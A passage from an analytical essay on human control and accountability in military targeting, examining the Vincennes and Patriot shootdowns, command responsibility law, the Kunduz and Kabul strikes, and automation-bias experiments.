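Everyone on board died. The tapes show an airliner climbing steadily inside its airway and transmitting the code the control tower had given it.

The operator who announced an F-14 had seen a Mode II code on a separate IFF display. He had selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost ninety seconds. The range setting had to be moved by hand to follow a track, so the device was still set to receive replies from the original distance, near the runway. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. The main system never recorded a Mode II code for the airliner, but within a minute another operator had tagged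 it as an F-14 on one of the large screens.

The second mistake is harder to explain. Once the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the petty officer updating the command team began reporting that it was descending, and towards the end he was shouting. His own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person already convinced of a threat unconsciously distorts new data to fit. Several of the petty officer's colleagues remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through on its way down, half a minute after the first missile hit it.

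The large screens in front of Captain Will Rogers could not show the aircraft's altitude in real time, so he depended on the air warfare officer at his left. General George Crist, the regional commander who reviewed Fogarty's findings, pointed out that this officer could have checked the altitude by glancing at the console in front of him. The officer trusted the petty officers' reports instead. Rogers had moved him from another post because he was the ship's best officer in air warfare, and an inexperienced man had taken over the old post. According to the US Department of Defense, that removed a double check on the information reaching the captain.

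### Who could have stopped the launch

Rogers first heard that the aircraft might be a threat about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire. Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft was coming within ten miles. Rogers was occupied with the boats for most of the three minutes and forty seconds. To bring the remaining gun to bear, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks.

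Rogers could still refuse to fire, and he did so once. He had told the task force commander that he would fire at 20 miles, but when the aircraft reached that range he waited, because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. An officer had also jumped up and said that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers had raised a hand to show that he had heard.

The task force commander was in a much weaker position. He could have withheld his approval, and he did tell the Vincennes to warn the aircraft before firing. But he had no usable live data link, so everything he knew about the track came from the crew seeking his approval, who had told him that an Iranian F-14 was approaching. His approval gave the decision a more senior officer's backing but added no evidence for it.

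Only Rogers and his tactical action officer had authority to release weapons. Others had to press buttons before a missile could launch, but the tapes show that this was not much of a safeguard. One operator requested a guidance radar more than twenty times, and most of the requests failed because a colleague had not completed the authorisation. That colleague kept pressing "engage" when he needed to choose a weapon. Their confusion slowed the launch, and nothing suggests that either of them was reconsidering the attack.

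The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Two of its crew recalled judging it to be an Iranian civilian flight, though the officer they said they had told did not remember this. The captain decided that the aircraft posed no threat, noted its height as 11,000 feet and turned his attention elsewhere. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and he was not in a gunfight. But the correct height was available to a crew that looked for it, and consoles aboard the Vincennes showed the same figure.

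Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on what the computer system showed. Crist thought the final report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it mattered, since an attacker can climb as well as dive, and the aircraft had not answered any of the warnings. The ships sent four warnings on the civilian emergency frequency, which the pilots were probably too busy to monitor after take-off. The timing gives Crowe's view some support, because the descent reports started only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and Rogers had announced his intention to fire more than two minutes earlier. But Rogers had been willing to wait when the aircraft was 20 miles away, and a report that it was climbing might have made him wait a little longer, although it would soon have been too close for his missiles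 to work well.

A standing instruction, written by someone who was not on the ship, also influenced the decision. It required crews to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crowe argued that because of this, Rogers would have had to treat the airliner as possibly hostile even if nobody had mistaken it for an F-14. If that is right, whoever wrote the instruction did more to endanger flight 655 than the operator who misread the IFF display. Crist ordered a correction to the instruction.

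### How the United States explained the shooting

The first official account was wrong in almost every important detail. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had said that the aircraft was outside its normal corridor and diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and more than 500 miles an hour. The Vincennes had reported that it was at 7,800 feet and descending. The petty officer's mistake thus reached the public as fact, although the ship's tapes contradicted it.

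Findings from the investigation leaked before publication. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the investigators blamed the sailors rather than Aegis, and that senior naval officers had feared for weeks that the shooting would discredit the system. So far this looks like one of Elish's moral crumple zones.

The official conclusion did not fit her pattern. The Pentagon acknowledged the crew's errors, but Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy. Crowe wrote that Iran bore the principal responsibility because it had started the fight with the boats and let an airliner fly into it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quoted President Reagan's spokesman, who also traced the accident to Iran's war.

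Crist had reported an administrative censure of one officer in the form of a non-punitive letter, a private document that points out lessons and stays off the officer's record. Censors blacked out the name, but the Los Angeles Times reported that the inquiry faulted a Commander Lustig for not adequately verifying the information he gave the captain. In a fuller release by the US Department of Defense, Crowe objected that the officer's performance was not culpable and that the letter could hardly stay private after so much publicity. Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defence, then had the censure withdrawn.

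The investigators also found that Aegis had worked as designed, and Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. But he wanted its screens to show whether a track was climbing or descending, and to separate vital information from the rest. Fogarty asked the Navy to find a way to make the IFF range setting follow the selected track. These recommendations imply that the design had made the crew's mistakes easier to make, even though the computer had held accurate data throughout.

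Wu expects a named human to make it easier both to assign blame and to justify what happened. Rogers mostly made the shootdown easier to justify. The Pentagon could say, largely truthfully, that a captain had a few minutes to protect his crew. A computer that had killed 290 people under the same rules would have been much harder to defend.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no response. The crew fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry,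 which listed eight groups of contributory factors, five of them concerning Patriot and how the US Army was using it.

The Patriot software wrongly classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because it used very broad criteria, which were based on the many such missiles available around the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence at anything that met the criteria.

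The crew had about a minute to decide. (The Cove's *Lessons Learned Blue Blue Air Defence Capabilities*, an Australian Army article, counts three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, including the missile's flight.) Training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had covered generic threats but had not prepared them to recognise false alarms or the particular threats they would face in Iraq.

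The crew also had very few ways to check the classification. The battery was operating "autonomously", which here means that it had no direct link to battalion headquarters, because the equipment for one was still on its way from the United States. It could reach headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and its crew could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode I, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft were using. Its equipment for encrypted IFF worked, but the Tornado's did not, probably because of a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The Tornado's British crew had checked their switches and did not know that their own side could not identify them.

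The Patriot crew could have saved the Tornado by holding fire. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had no particular reason to expect this and no information indicating that they should hold fire on this track. Waiting could have killed them if the track had been a real missile.

### The two later incidents

In early April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18. The Register (2004) reports that its pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel that reviewed Patriot's performance in the war.

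In the third incident, an American F-16 fired first. Its pilot attacked a Patriot radar because he believed it belonged to an enemy missile system. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked his aircraft before he attacked. A pilot who learns that a radar is tracking him has to decide quickly whether it is hostile, so a battery's mistake can force a hurried decision on someone outside the battery.

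The Defense Science Board judged Patriot a substantial success overall. All nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas drew Patriot fire, and none did any damage. The panel found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. Encrypted IFF had performed very badly, as it had in many exercises before the war, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Data did not flow properly between Patriot and the other air defence systems, so a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's way of operating was poorly suited to the conditions, because it was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software.

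Such a design suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq the nine missiles arrived over thirty days in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, and the panel put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at about 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, software that recognised every real missile and misclassified only one friendly flight in 4,000 as a missile would produce as many false alarms as true ones. An operator who knew this would have good reason to hesitate over any single alarm. The crews had learned not to hesitate, although planners could have estimated the numbers of friendly flights and Iraqi missiles before the war.

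John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied Patriot's crews after the incidents. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argues that automation had turned operators into supervisors and that supervising can be the harder job. People find it difficult to watch a usually reliable machine for hours and then overrule it within seconds. They can do it only if they understand how the machine works and when it tends to be wrong. According to Hawley, tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor trained crews to deal with it. He therefore doubts that a person in the loop provides real control unless that person has the expertise to question the machine. Hawley had himself worked on Patriot for decades, but his account of the training agrees with those of the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board.

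### Where responsibility went after the Patriot incidents

The American investigation into the Tornado reached much the same outcome as the Vincennes inquiry. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, and that nobody faced charges or discipline. American officials attributed the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's transponder.

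Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented his country's findings to parliament, also mentioned the transponder, but he listed it alongside the broad criteria in the software and the weak rules of engagement, and said that no single cause was to blame. The two governments agreed on most of the facts, but the Americans emphasised a fault in a British aircraft, while the longest part of the British list concerned an American weapon.

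Some British press coverage held the crew more responsible. A 2004 newspaper report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, called them inexperienced and quoted a defence source who blamed "human intervention and technical failure". The Ministry of Defence summary describes the crew as fully trained. If so, the weakness was in the Army's training, and more of it might have made them quicker to fire.

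In its published summary, the Defense Science Board recommended changes to software, displays and training, with more operator oversight of the battery's major actions. SpaceNews summed up the board's findings as a judgment that the military had given Patriot systems too much autonomy. That is a criticism of whoever chose to run them that way, but the summary attributes the choice to an "operating philosophy" and does not name any person or command.

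### Doubting a colleague and doubting a machine

People decided to fire at both flight 655 and the Tornado, so requiring human approval for every launch would not have prevented either shootdown. The decisions went wrong for nearly opposite reasons. Aboard the Vincennes, the computer had the correct height and IFF code, but the crew reported false ones to Captain Rogers. In Kuwait, the computer produced the false classification, and the crew passed it on unchanged. Relying more closely on the computer would have helped Rogers, but it misled the Patriot crew.

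The Tornado case therefore supports the claim of lost control much better than the Vincennes case does. The Patriot crew met two of the four conditions for control at the moment of attack, because they had the authority to refuse and a refusal would have worked. But they had hardly any time and almost no independent evidence, and nobody in the battery could have discovered the mistake by reading a display more carefully. Rogers was short of time too, but an officer beside him could have corrected the altitude by looking at a screen. Failing to use available information is also a failure of control, but the ship's team had a real chance to avoid it. The claim fits the Vincennes case only in part, and it fits the task force commander, who approved the attack without any data of his own, better than it fits the captain.

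The Vincennes investigators could link the launch to a named captain, a firing key and a time exact to the second, and the government publicly defended the captain's decision. In the Tornado case, investigators could say which battery had fired and that its crew had obeyed the rules, but the published findings named no individual and attributed the shootdown to criteria, procedures, doctrine and a power supply. This weakens the claim that keeping a human in the loop makes it possible to say who is responsible. The Army could identify the people who fired, yet the more carefully the inquiry explained their decision, the less responsibility it left with them, and it named no one else as responsible.

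## Command responsibility in law, and the strikes on Kunduz and Kabul

American officials cleared both the crew of the Vincennes and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The crews had believed they were firing at an enemy, and in international criminal law such an honest belief usually rules out a conviction, however many people died. A prosecutor can then look for a commander who failed to control the people who fired. Separately, another government can hold the attacking state responsible even if no individual is guilty. Having a named person approve strikes helps with fewer of these legal claims than one might expect.

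### What the person who attacks must have known

The Rome Statute is the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has never joined. Under Article 30, a person is normally guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge.

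The officer in the invented strike, who approved the destruction of a dental practice after eleven seconds, meant to destroy a building, but she thought it was a command post and did not know she was attacking civilians. Her haste does not change this, because an honest mistake rules out intent, knowledge and recklessness even when it is grossly negligent, as Heller points out in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. One of his examples is a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral because he mistakes them for Taliban fighters.

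Customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, sometimes accepts recklessness as grounds for guilt, meaning awareness that a crime could result. If a briefing had told the officer that one recommendation in ten was wrong, she would have known of a risk every time she pressed the key. Any gunner who fires near a town also knows of a risk, so a court would have to decide whether the risk was reasonable. A colleague who had never asked about the error rate would be safer from prosecution. Officers therefore have a reason not to ask, at least until something goes wrong. Heller argues that an operator could hardly plead ignorance after the same system had behaved unpredictably.

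The officer would not need a defence of superior orders, and she could not claim that the software had ordered her to fire. Article 33 allows the defence narrowly, and only for orders from a government or a superior, so a score of 87 does not qualify.

Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the law makes the final operator alone responsible for outcomes they could not realistically predict or prevent. This is wrong about war-crimes law, because an operator who could not have predicted the outcome has a good defence. It is more accurate about public blame and military discipline, which do not depend on proving what the operator knew.

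### Yamashita and the duty to control troops

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944 until Japan's surrender. His prosecutors listed 123 acts by his troops, including a campaign in Batangas Province in which they said the troops had mistreated and killed more than 25,000 unarmed civilians. The charge alleged that he had failed in his duty to control his men, not that he had ordered or committed any of these acts. An American military commission sentenced him to death in December 1945. He was executed on 23 February 1946, according to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*.

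The US Supreme Court had by then rejected Yamashita's last appeal. The opinions appear in *United States, In re Yamashita*, a case study by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote for the majority that a commander must take the measures within his power to stop his troops from committing atrocities. Otherwise, he reasoned, the law of war would largely fail to protect civilians and prisoners. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, writing that American forces had spent months destroying Yamashita's communications and breaking up his army, and were now condemning him for "inefficiency in controlling your troops".

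Both opinions treated control as relevant. Stone noted that nobody claimed the commission had blamed Yamashita for failing to do things beyond his control. The commission had considered the state of his communications, supplies and staff, and still found that he had done less than the circumstances required. Murphy thought that nobody could fairly judge whether a commander under constant attack had done enough, least of all the army attacking him. He also denied that international law recognised the offence. The majority did not weigh the evidence for itself. If Murphy was right about the facts, the commission sentenced Yamashita to death because he still held his post after losing control of his troops. That would be a clear case of attribution without control in an entirely human chain of command.

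### Command responsibility element by element

Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets out the duty as a list of conditions. A military commander is liable only if they had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the forces that committed the crime. International courts generally ask whether the commander had the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. The formal chain of command is evidence of this, but someone who acts as a commander without formally being one can also be liable.

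Effective control in this sense is control over people, so it differs from operational control. A commander asleep in another city has no operational control over a missile already in flight. But he may have effective control over the crew that launched it, because he could have trained them differently, given them other orders or removed them the week before. The law can therefore hold someone responsible even if they could have done nothing at the last minute, provided they could have done something earlier.

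Command responsibility requires that forces under the commander committed a crime. According to Heller, nearly all scholars agree that a machine cannot be a subordinate for this purpose, since it cannot commit a crime. The people who operate it can commit crimes, and prosecutors need not know exactly which of them did. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it is enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit under the accused's control.

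The commander must also have known about the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". This second standard amounts to negligence, and it applies only to military commanders and people acting as military commanders. A civilian superior, such as a manager at a software company, must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

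Finally, the commander must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent the crimes, repress them or report them for prosecution. The crimes must also have resulted from his failure to exercise proper control. Murphy's objection still has some force here. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced in commanding troops remotely in a foreign country.

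Commanders have wider duties under humanitarian law than under criminal law. The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* explains that a commander can violate humanitarian law by conduct that is not a war crime under the Rome Statute.

### The commander who set the pace and the developer

Suppose that the officer's superior expected a hundred approvals a night and should have known that nobody could check so many. He had effective control over her and could easily have slowed the work down. He would still not be liable under command responsibility, because an officer who approved in good faith committed no crime for him to prevent or punish. A prosecutor could use the easier "should have known" standard against him only after proving that the officer's conduct met the statute's most demanding standard.

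The result changes if another officer sees ambulances outside a building, realises that it is a clinic and approves the strike anyway because she is behind on her quota. She has committed a crime, and the quota is evidence against the commander. He can therefore be held responsible for the pace he set only if a subordinate acts with a guilty mind, even though most of the harm from that pace may come from subordinates who act without one.

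A prosecutor might try to charge him directly under Article 30, which covers consequences a person knows will occur in the ordinary course of events. Someone who orders a thousand approvals a week may know that dozens will be wrong. But every commander of a long bombing campaign knows that some bombs will hit the wrong place, and prosecutors do not generally treat this knowledge as an intention to attack civilians. The case against him would be stronger if he knew that a particular kind of recommendation was mostly wrong, such as those for houses whose records were more than a year old, and left them in the queue.

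The developer of a weapon is further from its use than the officer who activates it. Heller imagines an autonomous weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about this weakness, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

That conclusion seems too quick. A person normally aids a crime that somebody else commits, and the officer in this example has committed none. The Rome Statute also requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, whereas a programmer who kept quiet about a weakness may have wanted only to meet a deadline. The statute does let a court convict someone who commits a crime through another person, even an innocent one, but the programmer would then need the same guilty mind as any other perpetrator.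 Heller is still right that involving more people gives prosecutors more chances to find one who knew. But if a developer simply overlooked the two-year-old record, neither the developer nor their managers are criminally liable.

### The state, which needs no guilty individual

States answer for their armed forces under rules separate from those for individuals. Article 25(4) of the *Rome Statute*, as published by Public.Law, provides that no provision on individual criminal responsibility affects the responsibility of states. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, and it then owes reparation. The conduct of soldiers on duty is attributable to their state almost automatically.

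Establishing a breach is the difficult part. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A government could argue that a reasonable mistake broke no rule, but an eleven-second check against an old record would be hard to defend. A judge could also consider different people's failures together. The developer overlooked the date, the commander set the quota and the officer did not ask for the video. Even if none of them committed a crime, the state that employed or hired them plainly failed to verify its target.

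State responsibility is the route best suited to machine errors. The armed forces would have been just as responsible for a weapon they had sent out to select targets by itself, so human approval would be unnecessary if the only aim were to attribute a strike to a state.

State responsibility is hard to enforce. Families usually cannot sue a foreign government over a wartime attack, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there over the attack on flight 655. The two governments settled in 1996, with the United States agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. Nobody had been punished for the attack, and no judge ruled on whether it was lawful.

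### The dispute between Heller and Bo

Campaigners call it an "accountability gap" when an autonomous weapon kills civilians and criminal law can convict nobody. Human Rights Watch and others treat this gap as a reason to ban such weapons.

Heller, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, accepts that the gap exists but argues that it is an objection to autonomous weapons only if they make it larger, since criminal law already excuses human mistakes in the same way. A bombardier who aims at a military base cannot be convicted if the wind carries some of the bombs into a neighbourhood, nor can a soldier who fires at an ambulance he takes for a tank. Their commanders cannot be convicted either, because there was no crime to prevent. Heller finds that autonomous weapons might widen the gap in only one narrow situation, where the guilty person is impossible to identify and belongs to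 a group outside any chain of command, military or civilian.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that the existing gap is real but that nobody should accept it as inevitable. Besides the legal rules, she attributes the gap to several causes, including a lack of political will to pursue unintended harm and a belief that a certain number of mistakes is unavoidable. Calling something a "mistake" can also hide a systemic fault in the targeting process. The targeting analyst blames pressure from the commander, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone involved can feel innocent.

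She also thinks Heller compares the wrong things. Armed forces mostly combine people with software, so both often contribute to an error. People choose the training data and the target profile, and the software then determines what other people see. Good statistics on how often human targeting goes wrong don't exist either, which makes it hard to show that machines do better.

Bo wants lawyers to reconsider what counts as the criminal act, what the accused must have known and how an early decision can cause a later death. She expects prosecutors to rely more on omissions, such as failing to supervise a system, and on whether a person could foresee the risk. This is partly a forecast, because nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system when she wrote. She also recognises that if courts convict people for taking known risks, they may convict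 the operator, who is the easiest to find and may have had the least control.

Heller's narrow argument is the stronger one. A soldier's honest mistake and a machine's unforeseeable one have the same consequences in criminal law, and Bo does not really deny this. But Heller's test, whether autonomous weapons will make "unaccountable errors more often than human soldiers", could mean more often per attack or more often in total. Suppose a human staff produces 100 targets a month and gets 10 per cent wrong, while a staff with software produces 1,000 and gets 5 per cent wrong. The software halves the error rate but raises the number of mistaken strikes for which nobody is liable from 10 a month to 50. Whether this is worse overall depends on what the extra attacks achieve and what the army would otherwise have done. But the gap in liability that people have tolerated for human mistakes could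 grow a great deal without any change in the law.

Heller's claim about human mistakes can also be checked against cases in which people chose the target themselves.

### The hospital in Kunduz

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma centre in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders). The charity says the attack killed 42 people, including 14 of its staff, and wounded dozens more.

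American special forces had been fighting alongside Afghan troops in Kunduz for almost five days. The Afghans planned to clear a building that they believed insurgents were holding, and asked for air support. The American ground commander could see neither that building nor the hospital, which stood about 400 metres away. According to a summary of the investigation by CENTCOM (2016), the US military command for the region, the aircrew mistook the hospital for the target building, and everyone in the aircraft and on the ground believed that they were hitting the right target. The investigators blamed human errors, failures of process and equipment, fatigue and the pace of operations.

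The attack lasted about half an hour, so the people involved had more time to stop it than the Patriot crew had. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, told reporters in November 2015 that the crew gave its headquarters the target's coordinates a minute before firing. The headquarters had access to a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched.

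Campbell concluded that some personnel had failed to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The investigators did not call these failures a war crime, and CENTCOM explained that the label is typically reserved for intentional acts. That official explanation, about a strike carried out by people, matches Heller's argument almost word for word. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) quotes a representative of the charity, who replied that armed groups cannot escape responsibility "simply by ruling out the intent to attack" a hospital.

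The investigators identified sixteen service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant action. Campbell removed an officer from command and sent five people out of the country. Others received reprimands, counselling or retraining, and three members of the aircrew had to go before boards reviewing their certification to fly. Nobody faced a court-martial (Eckel, 2016, *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined*). The military made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

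CENTCOM withheld the service members' names from the published documents, citing their privacy and the fact that some still held sensitive posts. Their superiors knew who had done what, but the families and Doctors Without Borders learned only how many people the military had disciplined and roughly how. The charity was still asking which forces, if any, had been able to see the intended target during the attack. It had wanted an independent inquiry but did not get one. The three generals who investigated came from outside Afghanistan, but Campbell, who commanded the forces that carried out the strike, appointed them, approved their findings and decided most of the penalties.

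Heller's point about missing intent explains the lack of war-crimes charges, but not the lack of other charges. American military law also punishes dereliction of duty, even through simple neglect, and involuntary manslaughter through culpable negligence. Neither offence requires that anyone meant to hit a hospital. Campbell had found breaches of the rules, which would have given a prosecutor some basis for charges. A court-martial might well have acquitted everyone, since the crew had been given poor information and had faulty equipment. But the law allowed the military to go further than reprimands, which gives some support to Bo's point about political will.

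### The car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in the courtyard of a house. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and commanders expected another attack. Analysts followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours and became convinced that he was carrying explosives. New York Times reporters later found that he had probably been loading containers of water. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first defended the attack as a "righteous strike".

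On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of CENTCOM, said that the strike was a mistake and that he was fully responsible for it. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported in November that nobody had broken the law, including the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes). The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought this was easy to miss in real time.

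Lloyd Austin, the secretary of defence, then asked two generals, McKenzie and the head of Special Operations Command, for recommendations. McKenzie had already publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. Neither general proposed any punishment, and in December the Pentagon announced that there would be none.

After the Kabul strike, responsibility was easy to assign because a four-star general accepted it and no software had chosen the target. Neither he nor anyone else was disciplined. After the Kunduz strike, the military disciplined sixteen people but withheld their names from the public. Two strikes cannot establish how often human mistakes go unpunished, and these two drew far more attention than most. But they do show that identifying a responsible person does not guarantee a sanction, even when people make the whole decision. Keeping a human in the loop is therefore not enough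 to ensure that mistakes have consequences.

The penalties did not follow the amount of control either. Analysts in Kabul had hours of video of the car they meant to track, but they wrongly took it for a threat. The crew over Kunduz had only a vague description of a building, and their sensors had pointed them to an empty field. We would expect harsher penalties for the Kabul strike on the usual view that better information brings more responsibility.

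### Machine output as moral insulation

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter by Filler from a Pentagon research centre in Hawaii, argues that any accountability gap with military AI comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology. A commander who delegates the execution of an attack is still responsible for it, because he makes the decision he must answer for when he authorises a system to attack certain kinds of target within certain limits, before anything is launched.

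Filler's model is the Navy, where a captain loses her command if her ship negligently collides with another, even if she was asleep at the time. She is held responsible because she was supposed to build a crew that could sail safely without her. This is a much broader idea of responsibility than the one in Article 28, and it does not require a guilty subordinate. The penalty is also dismissal rather than prison, which makes it easier to accept holding her responsible when she had no control.

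Filler worries most that leaders will treat a machine's output as "moral insulation". A strike passes through data processing, classification, a confidence score and a recommendation, and each person involved can feel like a technician. The leader at the end can then believe that the system certified the risk and experience the killing as technically authorised. Filler adds that claims of limited knowledge can push blame down to operators who had little ability to intervene, while diluting it among those above them. Detailed logs can show who approved what, but they do not solve this, because someone still has to use them to hold a person to account.

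The Kunduz and Kabul strikes suggest that leaders can be shielded from responsibility even without a machine. Officials attributed the Kunduz strike to fatigue, faulty equipment and the fog of war, and the Kabul strike to confirmation bias and poor communication. These explanations were probably true, but they left very little for any particular person to answer for. Software would make such explanations easier to give, because an analyst who misread a video can be asked what he thought he saw, while a software-generated score of 87 may have no explanation that anyone in the room understands.

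Filler goes too far in tracing every gap to an institution's choice. Sometimes careful people with a well-tested system will still hit the wrong house without anyone having chosen badly or been negligent. States arguably chose the gap when they limited most war crimes to intentional acts, but they had a decent reason, since soldiers have to act on bad information and a court can always find something they might have checked. Filler's claim is more convincing for forms of accountability short of prison, because an army can decide in advance who is responsible for outdated records and how many approvals an officer may give in an hour.

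It can also apply the test Filler proposes, under which commanders may delegate an attack to a system only if they can explain when it is reliable and when it is not. The commander who wanted a hundred approvals a night would fail this test, and his superiors could remove him even though the officer below him had committed no crime. This would hold accountable the person whom command responsibility misses. But it would depend on superiors being willing to act, and after Kabul the two generals whom Austin consulted recommended no punishment for anyone.

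## Experiments on checking machines and on assigning blame

Experimenters can show many people the same false recommendation and count how many accept it. They can also give readers accounts of the same disaster with different decision-makers and ask who was at fault. An inquiry into a strike examines a single decision after the outcome is known, so it cannot show how often other officers in the same position would have noticed the mistake, or whether people would have blamed the officer less if she had had no real chance to notice it.

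### A fallible computer and perfect gauges

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an influential early experiment that used a simple flight simulator to compare people's errors with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

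Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had a computer that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned this half that the computer could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave six false instructions.

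| Average per student | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary events handled correctly (of 88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| False instructions followed (of 6) | 3.9 | none given |
| Correct overall (of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Psychologists call it an error of omission when someone misses an event because the computer did not announce it, and an error of commission when someone acts on a false instruction. Students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3 per cent. Those with the computer also followed 65 per cent of the false instructions, although a gauge or map that they knew to be accurate contradicted every one. They rejected the other 35 per cent, which would be a detection rate, d, of 0.35 in the calculation about the invented targeting cell, about midway between the rates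 for the attentive reviewer and the hurried one.

The published abstract reports that the students without a computer did better, but the NASA report shows that the students with one did better overall. The unaided students did better on the events where the computer failed, and the computer was right about all the others. Whether the computer was worth having therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is. On these figures, it led students to respond to about nine more real events and to act on about four false instructions. The computer did more harm than good if acting on a false instruction is more than about 2.3 times as bad as missing a real event, and most people would put the bombing of a dental practice well above that ratio.

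On average, the students thought the computer gave correct instructions 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. Those who felt that the computer let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to doubt that formal responsibility alone will make a person check a machine.

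Students working for course credit had little at stake, and the joystick task took up much of their attention. But professional pilots did no better on one test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

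### Redirecting missiles in flight

Around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Navy was developing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect after launch. The Navy expected to have as many as 128 missiles in the air in a single strike. If a new target appeared, such as an anti-aircraft launcher that had just switched on its radar, someone would have to choose which missile to divert.

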